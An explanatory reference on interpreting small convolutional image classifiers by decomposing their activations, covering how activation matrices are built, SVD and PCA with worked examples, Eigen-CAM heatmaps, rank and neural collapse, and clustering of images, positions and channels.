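# Activation decomposition methods for interpreting small convolutional image classifiers

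## What a small convolutional classifier computes, and how its activations become a matrix

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs one score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. In between, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, none of which has a predefined meaning. Activation decomposition methods rewrite these activations as a few directions, groups or parts that a person can examine one at a time. They include singular value decomposition (SVD), clustering, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse coding. All of them start from a table of activations, and there is more than one sensible way to fill in that table.

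### From pixels to logits

The input is a 28 by 28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, white on black, stored as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The example network is deliberately simple, with a single convolutional layer of 32 filters. Each filter is a 3 by 3 block of weights plus one extra number, the bias. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the nine products and the bias, and writes the sum into an output grid. It then moves the block one pixel along and repeats the calculation. A border of zeros around the picture keeps the output grid at 28 by 28. Each filter's output grid is called a channel, so the layer produces 32 channels.

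Suppose one of the filters has a bias of zero and three identical rows of −1, 0, 1. At the left edge of a white stroke on a black background, each row contributes 1 and the sum is 3. At the right edge the sum is −3, and over plain black or plain white it is 0. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero, so this channel becomes a map of the left edges of strokes.

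Max-pooling then divides each channel into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, which shrinks the grid to 14 by 14. This deliberately discards some information about exact position. LeCun (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, explained why using the digit seven. The end of a horizontal stroke at upper left, a corner at upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down are enough to identify a seven, but their exact positions vary between writers, so a network that relied on those positions would do worse.

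The image is now represented by 32 channels of 14 by 14 activations, or 6,272 in total. A dense layer of 64 units follows, and each unit takes a weighted sum of all 6,272 activations, adds a bias and applies ReLU. This is the penultimate layer, because only the layer that computes the class scores comes after it. That last layer forms ten weighted sums of the 64 activations. These sums are the logits, the raw scores for the ten digits. The network predicts the digit with the largest logit, and the softmax function can convert the logits into probabilities. The whole network has 402,442 parameters (weights and biases), 320 of them in the convolutional layer.

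The count is only 320 because a filter applies the same nine weights at every position. LeNet-5, LeCun's digit recognizer, has 345,308 connections but only 60,000 free parameters. Sharing weights also means that if the input image shifts, the channel's pattern shifts with it and otherwise stays the same. A value of 3 in the edge channel therefore means a left-hand edge wherever it occurs in the grid.

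Unlike the plain network, LeNet-5 has two rounds of convolution and pooling before its dense layers, pools by averaging instead of taking the maximum, and uses a squashing function instead of ReLU. The squashing function can output negative numbers, and NMF can't be applied directly to activations that contain them.

### The datasets, and what counts as small

Most of the experiments on small classifiers use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format, including image size and number of classes, but shows ten kinds of clothing. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour images of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

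MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not equally hard. In *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, Nøkland and Eidnes (2019) trained one network design on all three with ordinary backpropagation and got test errors of 0.26%, 4.53% and 5.99%, respectively. These results come from single runs, and the training recipe varied a little between datasets. They called MNIST "trivial to learn" and warned that good performance on it reveals little about harder tasks. An easy task may well suit someone studying a network's internals, but a clean decomposition of a digit classifier is likewise weak evidence that a CIFAR-10 network will decompose as cleanly.

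VGG8B is a shortened relative of VGG16, a well-known network for large photographs. It has two versions, and Manovi (2026) describes the narrower one, VGG8b, in the thesis *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*. It has six convolutional layers and two dense ones. The thesis also develops the peephole method, which combines SVD with clustering. Manovi, Capelli and colleagues first tried this method in *SVD-based Peephole* (2024), on a VGG-type network with CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Barrancos later applied it to MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. *Padé Activation Units* (2019) lists the smallest network of the group, a LeNet with max-pooling, which is close to the LeNet-type networks people now build for MNIST.

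| Network | Output classes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, as LeCun built it | 10 | 60,000 |
| LeNet with max-pooling and ReLU | 10 | 61,706 |
| VGG8b, Manovi's version | 10 | about 3.25 million |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,000 | about 3.5 million |
| VGG8B, Nøkland and Eidnes's version | 10 | 7.3 million (MNIST), 8.9 million (CIFAR-10) |
| VGG16 | 1,000 | about 138 million |

"Small" here means tens of thousands to a few million parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to inspect. About two thirds of the weights in Manovi's VGG8b are in a single dense layer, while MobileNetV2 spreads a similar number over about fifty layers and takes much more work to inspect.

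One reason to study networks this small is that a person can inspect the whole network. The penultimate layer of LeNet-5 has 84 units, and a person can go through the images that activate each of them in an afternoon. By contrast, the first block of VGG16 alone produces about 3.2 million activations per image.

The experiments also take little compute. Nøkland and Eidnes trained all their networks, including some far bigger than VGG8B, on a single graphics processor. A researcher can therefore train the same network several times from different random initial weights and check whether a component reappears.

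With a small network, an experimenter can also make up a labelling rule for MNIST images, train the network on it until the predictions are nearly perfect, and then check whether a decomposition recovers the rule. Explanations of a network trained on ordinary photographs can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what rule the network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists such "model organisms" among the ways to validate an interpretation.

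Some small networks also have practical uses. Toulaoui, Khalfi and Hafidi, in *Deep Neural Network Compression via Data-Driven Low-Rank Singular Value Decomposition*, point to devices with limited computing power, response time and energy. Manovi considers satellites, where a check on the classifier's reliability has to run on board within a strict computing limit.

### Why a single channel is a poor unit of explanation

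Many units in image networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues recount how early researchers found this when they tried to explain layers by describing what each channel responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. The label "cat detector" would describe only part of what it responds to. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the standard methods for drawing a unit's preferred image were not built to show several concepts at once, which makes the problem worse.

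Polysemanticity seems to increase with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored every channel in two successive stages of a network, and the median score in the later stage was higher than three quarters of the scores in the earlier one. That network's channels respond to dog faces and car wheels, so the result isn't direct evidence about digit classifiers.

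Channels also fail in the opposite way, when one useful signal is spread over several of them. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two copies of a compact convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They searched the same layer of both copies for weighted combinations of units whose outputs agreed, then kept only the top few combinations and measured accuracy without retraining. In a dense layer of 512 units, 25 combinations gave nearly the accuracy of the full layer. Keeping 100 individual units, chosen for their importance to the combinations, gave lower accuracy than keeping the top 20 combinations. Raghu and colleagues concluded that each of the 20 draws on five or more units on average. A better choice of 100 units might have narrowed the gap, so I would rely more on the figure of 25 out of 512 than on the figure of five.

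The remedy for both failures is to use a direction, rather than a single channel, as the unit. At any one position in the 14 by 14 grid, the 32 channels supply 32 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 32-dimensional space with one axis per channel. A direction is a list of 32 weights, and a point's score along it is the weighted sum of the point's coordinates. A single channel is the special case with one weight of 1 and 31 weights of 0.

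Suppose channel A responds with 4 to loops and horizontal bars, and channel B responds with 4 to loops and diagonal strokes. Neither channel's response is enough to distinguish a loop from the other shape that activates that channel. The direction that gives both channels a weight of 1 produces 8 for a loop and 4 for a bar or a diagonal, so a cut-off at 6 picks out the loops.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods built on this idea, most of which pair a human concept with a vector in a layer's activation space. The claim that concepts lie along directions is still an assumption. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that some concepts in some networks do not. They add that SVD and similar methods cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, even if it encodes more concepts than that.

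### Three ways to build the activation matrix

An activation matrix is a table of one layer's activations over many images. For a dense layer, each image is a row and each unit is a column, so 10,000 images and 64 units give a 10,000 by 64 matrix. A convolutional layer also has spatial positions, which can be put in the rows, put in the columns, or averaged over. One example is the pooled layer from above, which has 32 channels of 14 by 14, applied to the 10,000 test images of MNIST.

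With one row per position, every image contributes 14 × 14 = 196 rows, and the matrix is 1,960,000 by 32. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) uses this layout on larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Weight sharing justifies the layout because it makes a column mean the same thing at every position. Similar stroke edges at the top of one image and the bottom of another produce similar rows, so a method can recognize them as one pattern. Arranging a component's scores for one image into a 14 × 14 map also shows where the component is active. However, the corner and the two stroke ends that make up LeCun's seven fall into separate rows, and the matrix does not record that they came from the same image.

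This layout also produces many rows from few images. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) uses this to cluster the positions of single images inside VGG16. However, neighbouring positions draw on overlapping sets of pixels, so 1,960,000 rows hold far less information than that many independent rows would.

Flattening each image's 6,272 activations into one row gives a 10,000 by 6,272 matrix, with the same 62,720,000 numbers as the first layout. The parts of the seven now share a row, each in its own columns, so a component can be a whole spatial arrangement such as "bar at the top, stroke below". However, the same edge one cell further left falls in a different column, and the method has no information that the two columns are related. This is less of a problem for centred digits than for CIFAR-10 animals, which can appear anywhere in the frame. There are also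 fewer than two images per column, so the weaker components may reflect the particular sample of images more than the network. Size quickly becomes a problem too, since one flattened row for the first block of VGG16 would have over three million entries.

Raghu and colleagues used both layouts, depending on what they were comparing. They treated positions as data points when comparing two versions of the same layer, because the positions correspond, and flattened the activations when comparing two different layers, because the positions don't match up.

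The third layout averages each channel over its 196 positions and keeps one row per image, which gives a 10,000 by 32 matrix. This is 196 times smaller than the others, and Schwalbe notes that researchers adopted it to save memory. It records how much of each channel's pattern an image contains, and it barely changes when the object moves. It discards location, so no one can trace a component back to a region of the picture. It also loses the distinction between strength and extent, since a response of 19.6 at a single position and a response of 0.1 at all 196 positions both average to 0.1.

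The right layout therefore depends on the question. One row per position works well for finding local parts, flattened rows for finding arrangements of parts in centred images, and averaged rows for comparing whole images by content.

### The general form: A ≈ UW

Call the matrix A, with n rows and d columns. A decomposition of rank k approximates it as

A ≈ UW,

where W has k rows and d columns and U has n rows and k columns. Each row of W is a component, written in the same coordinates as the activations. Each row of U holds the k scores that say how much of every component goes into the matching row of A. In symbols, row i of A is approximately uᵢ₁w₁ + uᵢ₂w₂ + … + uᵢₖwₖ. For the position matrix with k = 5, the components come to just 5 × 32 = 160 numbers, and each column of U refolds into 10,000 maps of 14 by 14. The usual measure of fit is the sum of squared differences between A and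 UW.

Infinitely many sets of components can fit A equally well. For example, if a row of A equals 3w₁ + w₂, it also equals 2w₁ + (w₁ + w₂), so w₁ and w₁ + w₂ reconstruct that row as well as w₁ and w₂ do. The same substitution works for every row of the matrix. We therefore use constraints on U and W to choose among the possible components.

Nøkland and Eidnes describe the main cases. Requiring the components to be orthogonal gives principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD applied after subtracting each column's mean. Requiring each row of U to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives k-means clustering, with the cluster centres as the rows of W. Forbidding negative numbers in both matrices gives NMF, and penalizing large scores so that most fall to zero gives sparse coding. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) adds sparse autoencoders, in which a small trained network computes the scores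 and only a limited number in each row can be non-zero. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) says that the unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints".

The choice of factorization method affects how many components contribute to each row. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), which brought the concept-extraction methods for image networks under this one formula, places k-means at the sparse extreme, with one component per row, and PCA at the dense extreme, where nearly every component contributes to every row. NMF falls between them. It reconstructs the activations less accurately than PCA, but people find its components easier to interpret. Only an intervention on the network can test whether it relies on any of these components.

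## Singular value decomposition of the activations

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a layer's activations into orthogonal components, each accounting for as much as possible of what the earlier ones left over. These requirements determine every component except for its sign, unless two components account for equal amounts. SVD is an obvious first method to try on a layer because it needs no training or starting guess, and the user only has to decide how many components to keep.

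### The procedure

1. Collect. Fill in the activation matrix A for one layer, in whichever layout suits the question.
2. Centre. Subtract each column's mean from that column, and store the means.
3. Factor. Write the centred matrix as A = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, which are perpendicular directions of length 1 in channel space. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, none of them negative. Row i of the product US holds the scores of row i of A.
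4. Choose a rank k, and keep the first k columns of V.
5. Project. For any new row of activations, subtract the stored means and take the dot product with each component. This gives k scores. To return to channel space, multiply each component by its score, add up the results and add the means back.

In the general form A ≈ UW, the score matrix is US and the component matrix W is Vᵀ.

A result that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936 justifies step 4. Among all matrices of rank k or lower, the one built from the first k components has the smallest sum of squared differences from A. The remaining error is s²ₖ₊₁ + s²ₖ₊₂ + …, the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The squares of all the singular values add up to the total sum of squares in A, so each component accounts for a share of that total. These shares describe only the activation matrix, so a direction with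 a tiny share can still determine the predicted class.

With the centring in step 2, this is PCA, which Mikriukov and colleagues describe by another route, as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The directions are the same because AᵀA = VS²Vᵀ, and this route is much cheaper for tall matrices. For the position layout, with 1,960,000 rows and 32 columns, a program only has to add up a 32 by 32 matrix batch by batch and never needs to hold A in memory. (The peephole method factors a layer's weights instead of its activations.)

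The flattened layout needs a 6,272 by 6,272 covariance matrix. Raghu and colleagues found a shortcut that works when the image set contains every shifted copy of each image and the convolutions wrap around at the borders. A discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel as a sum of waves, then splits the matrix into 196 separate blocks of 32 by 32. Under these conditions, every component is a wave pattern across the grid, whatever the pictures show. Stripes in the flattened components of a CIFAR-10 network may therefore come from objects appearing all over the frame, so they are poor evidence that the network detects stripes.

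There is no agreed rule for choosing k. Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, although the formula in their appendix sums the singular values rather than their squares. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2023) counts the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest one, which is equivalent to counting the singular values of A that exceed about 3% of the largest. These rules can give different ranks for the same layer, so a rank is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

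### Four images, two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels and four images produce the activations in the table. Each channel has a mean activation of 3. The difference between the network's two class logits is channel 1 minus channel 2.

| Image | Activations | After centring | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
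| 2 | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 | −2 |

Component 1 is (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which the channels rise together. Its squared scores add up to 8 + 8 = 16, so its singular value is 4. Component 2 is (1, −1)/√2, the direction in which one channel rises as the other falls. Its squared scores add up to 2 + 2 = 4, so its singular value is 2. The squared scores of both components total 20, so component 1 accounts for 80% of the variance and component 2 for 20%.

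Keeping only component 1 reconstructs the activations for the four images as (5, 5), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 3). The logit difference is then 0 for every image, so the output no longer favors either class. Images 3 and 4, which the network originally classified differently, now have identical activations. By Eckart and Young's measure, this is still the best possible reconstruction with one component.

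Raghu and colleagues justify their 99% cut-off by saying that many low-variance directions are primarily noise. That may well be true of their networks, but it doesn't follow from the SVD. One can check it by running the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations and seeing whether the predictions change.

Centring also matters. Without it, the sum of squares is 92 instead of 20, and the first direction accounts for 88 of the 92, about 96%. The mean alone contributes 72 of that 88. The component looks dominant mostly because activations after ReLU are never negative and so have a large mean.

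In this example the first uncentred direction is still (1, 1)/√2, because the mean lies along it. Adding 10 to channel 1 for every image leaves the centred components unchanged, since the differences between images are the same. But the first uncentred direction becomes about (0.97, 0.23), which is almost exactly the direction of the new mean, (13, 3). It then describes what the four images share instead of how they differ.

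### Reading a component

Each component is a list of weights, one per channel. The weights are rarely informative by themselves, so people interpret a component by looking at its scores.

When the activation matrix has one row per position, Mikriukov and colleagues enlarge a component's score map to the size of the image and overlay the two. For the simple digit network, each cell of the 14 by 14 map depends on a 4 by 4 patch of pixels, so it is natural to look at the few dozen patches with the highest scores. If they all show the tops of curved strokes, "tops of curved strokes" is a reasonable first label for the component.

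The lowest-scoring patches need as much attention as the highest-scoring ones, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. Multiplying the component and its scores by −1 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and two runs of the same software may give opposite signs. When Raghu and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same small regression task, the matched directions were nearly identical up to a sign. It also helps to look at some patches from the middle of the range, because a label based only on extremes can fit forty patches without describing the other 1.9 million.

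When the activation matrix has one row per image, we can compare each component's scores with the image classes. The simplest summary is the mean score for each digit. A more complete one is the share of the scores' variance that lies between classes rather than within them. A high share shows only that the component correlates with the class.

In the penultimate layer, we can calculate a component's effect on the logits directly, because the logits are weighted sums of the activations. A component's effect on the difference between two logits is its score multiplied by its dot product with the difference between the two classes' weights. In the four-image example, that dot product is 0 for component 1 and √2 for component 2, so image 3, which has a score of √2 on component 2, gets a logit difference of 2. This calculation doesn't work in earlier layers, because ReLU and pooling come between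 the component and the output.

In a large residual network trained on ImageNet, Raghu and colleagues also measured how well each layer's activations correlated with the logits for fire truck and for two pairs of similar dog breeds. The network became sensitive to the fire truck class in earlier layers than to the dog breeds, and the correlations for the two breeds in each pair stayed close across all layers.

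Some components have no readable meaning. Mikriukov and colleagues make the same point about unsupervised components in general, and they chose which layers to mine for components by inspecting the results subjectively. This is a sensible way to find good illustrations, but the illustrated components are not a random sample of the components PCA returns.

### Eigen-CAM: the first component as a heatmap

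*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses the score map as an explanation tool. It factors the last convolutional layer's output for a single image by SVD, projects that output onto the first component, and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image to produce a heatmap. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, weights the channels by how strongly they affect the score of a chosen class. Eigen-CAM uses neither a class nor gradients, so it needs only one forward pass.

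Their equations do not centre the activations. When activations are never negative, the first uncentred component can always be chosen to have no negative weights, so its heatmap mostly shows where the channels are active. On an MNIST digit, the heatmap would probably trace the stroke, whichever digit the network predicted.

Muhammad and Yeasin tested the heatmaps on five large ImageNet networks by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with the labelled object. With VGG-16, the error rate was 47.7%, against 55.2% for the best competitor. With ResNet-101, an older method had the lower error rate, 48.3% against their 55.3%. The comparison is loose because they set the brightness threshold separately for different networks and took most of the competitors' figures from an earlier paper. Those figures covered only correctly classified images, while theirs covered the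 full validation set. The test also measures only whether the heatmap finds the object, which a map of general activity can do when a photograph has one main subject.

Eigen-CAM can highlight the wrong subject when an image contains two. *CAManim* (2023) shows a picture of a cat and a dog in which Eigen-CAM highlights the dog although the target class is the cat. The user can switch to a different component, as Muhammad and Yeasin do in some of their examples, but has to know the right answer in advance. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) points out more generally that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction, and proposes gradient-based heatmaps for each principal component of a dense layer instead. *KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024) replaces standard PCA with kernel PCA, which can capture curved relationships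 between channels, and reports more precise maps on ImageNet.

Muhammad and Yeasin see the heatmaps' independence from the classifier as a strength. They altered photographs with DeepFool, which makes very small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it. VGG-16's predictions changed while the heatmaps stayed almost identical, so Muhammad and Yeasin inferred that the alterations mainly affect the dense layers. But the same result means that the heatmaps can't explain the predictions, since they stayed nearly the same when the predictions changed.

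The inference about the dense layers also looks doubtful. Mikriukov and colleagues compared activations before and after several attacks and found that they differed more in deeper layers. In the final layers they measured in ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) fell to nearly 0.2 under two of the attacks. This shows that convolutional activations can change a great deal under attack, but it doesn't directly refute the inference, because the attacks and most of the networks were different.

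### How rank changes with depth

In the 2017 SVCCA experiment, 25 combinations of units nearly preserved the accuracy of a 512-unit layer, an early sign that layers use far fewer directions than they have units. Raghu and colleagues used SVD only to discard the weakest directions, then chose combinations for their agreement between the two networks, so the 25 were not plain principal components. The number of high-variance directions needed for the same accuracy could be different. Raghu and colleagues also used shared directions to compress several consecutive top layers, in one case to 35% of their original size, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

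Masarczyk and colleagues trained fully connected networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and measured the numerical rank of the activations at every layer. They also attached a linear probe to each layer, a linear classifier trained on that layer's activations alone. In VGG-19, the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7. The later layers added little accuracy, but the rank kept falling until it was close to 10, the number of classes. They called these later layers "the tunnel". In a 13-layer fully connected network, the tunnel began at layer 4. In ResNet-34, it began at layer 20, but the rank stayed higher and spiked at layer 29, so the rank does not decline steadily in every network.

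The late layers, called the tunnel, discard information that the earlier layers had. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. A new probe on the layers before the tunnel reached 74.4% accuracy on the first five classes, while a retrained classifier after the tunnel reached only 56.1%. An SVD of a late layer will mostly return evidence about the classes, so an earlier layer is a better place to look for strokes, textures or backgrounds.

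The rank also drops early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. Raghu and colleagues had found that layers near the input reach their final form first. The two findings are compatible because the number of directions a layer uses can stabilize long before the directions themselves do.

These networks are all larger than the small classifiers in this reference. Masarczyk and colleagues found that adding layers to a fully connected network made the tunnel longer but didn't change where it started. They also found that shorter VGG networks did about as well as VGG-19 until they had fewer layers than the part before the tunnel. If VGG-19 needs about seven layers for CIFAR-10, Manovi's eight-layer VGG8b has little room for a tunnel. In a network like that, I expect any steep fall in rank to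 come in the last layer or two.

### Neural collapse and the C − 1 directions

Why should the rank end up near the number of classes? Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a geometric pattern that accounts for it. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. Four things happened in the penultimate layer:

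- The activations of all training images in a class converged to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart.
- The weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision came down to picking the nearest class mean.

In neural collapse, the class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so with ten digits the angle is about 96 degrees.

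If every image sits at its class mean, the activation matrix has only C different rows. With equal class sizes, these rows add up to zero after centring, so each is minus the sum of the others and at most C − 1 are linearly independent. Because the class means are arranged symmetrically, the C − 1 nonzero singular values are equal. For MNIST, SVD should therefore give nine components with 11.1% of the variance each and no variance in the rest.

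Components with equal singular values are hard to interpret because SVD does not determine their directions uniquely. With three classes, for example, the means form a triangle in a plane, and any two perpendicular axes in that plane satisfy the requirements of SVD equally well. Complete collapse therefore determines the nine-dimensional space for MNIST but leaves the nine individual components arbitrary, so it is better to interpret the class means themselves.

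Real small networks only approximate this. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained fully connected networks on MNIST with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10, but the ratio of within-class to between-class variance never fell below 0.076 in 600 epochs. Full collapse, which Rupa defined as a ratio below 0.01, required a second training phase with squared error. Strong weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, prevented full collapse, and the ratio stalled just above 0.05 in networks with the SiLU activation function.

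The count of nine dominant components holds up much better than the full pattern. A ratio of within-class to between-class variance of 0.076 means that about 93% of the variance lies between classes. The class means span only nine dimensions, and by Eckart and Young's result the top nine components capture at least as much variance as any other nine directions, so they hold at least 93%. Even at epoch 10, when the ratio was around 0.3, they held at least 77%. These bounds don't imply that the nine singular values are equal.

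Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, carried out about 3,900 training runs with two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam tended towards collapse, but networks trained with AdamW did not. Adam and AdamW are nearly the same algorithm, except that Adam includes weight decay in the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. With every optimizer they tried, collapse within 200 epochs required weight decay.

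In ResNet9 trained on Fashion-MNIST, AdamW cut the measure of within-class spread by 97% from its value at the start of training, but the final value was still five times Adam's. Zhao and colleagues warn that small but non-zero values like this can create an illusion of collapse. The singular values of the class means also kept growing and varied widely, so an AdamW network may well have about nine strong directions without the symmetry that theory predicts. Anyone reporting an SVD of a small classifier should state the optimizer and the weight decay.

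The number of strong components can also fall below nine. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) studied a simplified model in which the activations can take any value and then pass through linear layers. They proved that with ten classes and two or more of these layers, collapse is not the best solution. Weight decay favours lower rank, and one better arrangement puts the classes in pairs at opposite ends of a shared axis, which takes five directions instead of nine. They argue that training still often ends in collapse because wide networks have many more ways of reaching it. In their ten-class simulations, one run ended in collapse and another in the paired arrangement. A digit classifier with five strong components would therefore be unusual, but not necessarily a sign of a mistake.

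All of this concerns training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet18 whose activations collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set did not show the same collapse on the test set. An SVD of test activations should therefore have a longer tail of weak components than an SVD of training activations, and that tail is the place to look for images that are hard for the network to classify. Studies disagree on whether the geometry of collapse helps a network recognize inputs unlike its training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites one study in which representations close to collapse made such inputs harder to separate, and another that used the geometry to build a detector.

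### Where the components mislead

Close singular values can make the components unstable even without neural collapse. For example, four images with activations (5, 5), (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5) have two singular values of exactly 4 after mean-centering. Changing the first two images to (5.1, 5.1) and (0.9, 0.9) makes the first component (1, 1)/√2. Changing only channel 1 instead, from 5 to 5.1 and from 1 to 0.9 in all four images, makes the first component channel 1 alone, which is 45 degrees from (1, 1)/√2.

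The plane containing the two components is much more stable than either component alone. A simple precaution is to repeat the SVD on random halves of the images. If two components mix between halves, interpreting them together as a plane is safer than labeling them separately.

SVD requires its directions to be perpendicular, but the directions that matter in a network need not be. In a collapsed three-class network, they are the three class means, which are 120 degrees apart. SVD returns two directions 90 degrees apart, so at most one of them can point at a class mean. More generally, if the first component is a mixture of two overlapping patterns, every later component must be perpendicular to that mixture and may match neither pattern.

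Mixed signs make the components harder to describe in words. Component 2 of the first four-image example has weights of +0.71 and −0.71, so a high score can mean that channel 1 is strong or that channel 2 is weak. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because image 1 (both channels at 5) and image 2 (both at 1) each score zero. We can't say that such a component is "present" in an image the way a loop is present in a digit. Leaving out the centring helps only with the first component. If that component's weights are all positive, every later component must have both positive and negative weights to be perpendicular to it.

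SVD is also sensitive to the scale of each channel, which can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one channel's filter and bias by 10 and divide the weights that read from it by 10 without changing any prediction. Doing this to channel 1 in the first four-image example changes the first component from (1, 1)/√2 to about (0.998, 0.060), which is almost entirely channel 1 and accounts for over 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel, slightly changed which directions made up the top 99% of the variance.

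The usual way to remove each channel's arbitrary scale is to divide its column by its standard deviation before the SVD. However, a channel that hardly ever responds then affects the result as much as one that responds to every digit. Another option is to multiply each channel by the overall size of the weights that read from it in the next layer. If a channel's activations are 10 times larger and those weights are 10 times smaller, the two factors cancel. Channels that the next layer barely uses also have little effect on the SVD.

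## Clustering images, positions and channels by their activations

SVD describes each row of the activation matrix by its scores on several directions, while clustering assigns each row to one of a few groups with similar activations. The groups are easy to inspect because a person can look through their members. Their meaning depends on whether the rows represent images, positions or channels.

### Images, positions or channels

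Clustering images shows which inputs produce similar activations in a layer. In the penultimate layer of the simple digit network, one cluster might consist of sevens with a crossbar, separate from plain sevens.

Clustering positions shows which patches produce similar activations. In the pooled convolutional layer, one cluster might contain the tops of curved strokes from many digits. Colouring each cell of the 14 by 14 grid by its cluster gives a map of the image's parts. Much of an MNIST image is black, and cells that cover only black have identical activations, so one large cluster will usually contain background. ACE and activation atlases, two tools for large models, also group the activations of image regions.

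Clustering channels shows which ones are active together. It uses the transposed table, in which each of the 32 channels is a row listing its activations over images or over positions. This choice can change which channels are grouped together. For example, a second channel might have the mirror image of the left-edge filter described earlier, and so respond to right edges. Strokes have both edges, so the two channels' average activations tend to rise and fall together across images. Before pooling, however, the channels are never active at the same position, because one filter's output is exactly the negative of the other's and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Clustering by image averages would therefore group the two channels, while clustering by activations at single positions would probably separate them.

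### K-means, Ward's method and Gaussian mixtures

K-means starts with k centres, often k rows picked at random. It assigns each row to the nearest centre by Euclidean distance, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from rows to their centres. The final groups depend on the starting centres, so people usually run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the smallest total. K-means works best on round groups of similar width and tends to cut a long, thin group into pieces.

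Euclidean distance also combines differences in the kind of pattern with differences in its strength. Suppose a faint left edge gives activations (0.5, 0) in two channels, a strong left edge gives (3, 0) and a faint horizontal edge gives (0, 0.5). The two faint edges are 0.71 apart, while the two left edges are 2.5 apart, so k-means with two clusters groups the patches by contrast. Dividing each row by its length first makes the two left edges identical. This division is undefined for rows of zeros, and it scales very weak responses up to the same length as strong ones, so it makes sense to exclude background positions first.

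Ward's agglomerative method works from the bottom up. Every row begins as its own cluster, and at each step the method merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance within clusters. For clusters with n₁ and n₂ members and means m₁ and m₂, the added amount is

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖².

In Ward's method, merging two single rows that lie 2 apart raises the sum of squared distances to cluster means by 2, while merging two clusters of 100 rows with means 2 apart raises it by 200. The method therefore tends to merge small clusters early and, like k-means, to produce compact ones. The result is a tree that can be cut at any height to get more or fewer clusters. The standard version compares all pairs of rows, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 images and almost two trillion for the 1,960,000 positions, so clustering positions requires taking a random sample first.

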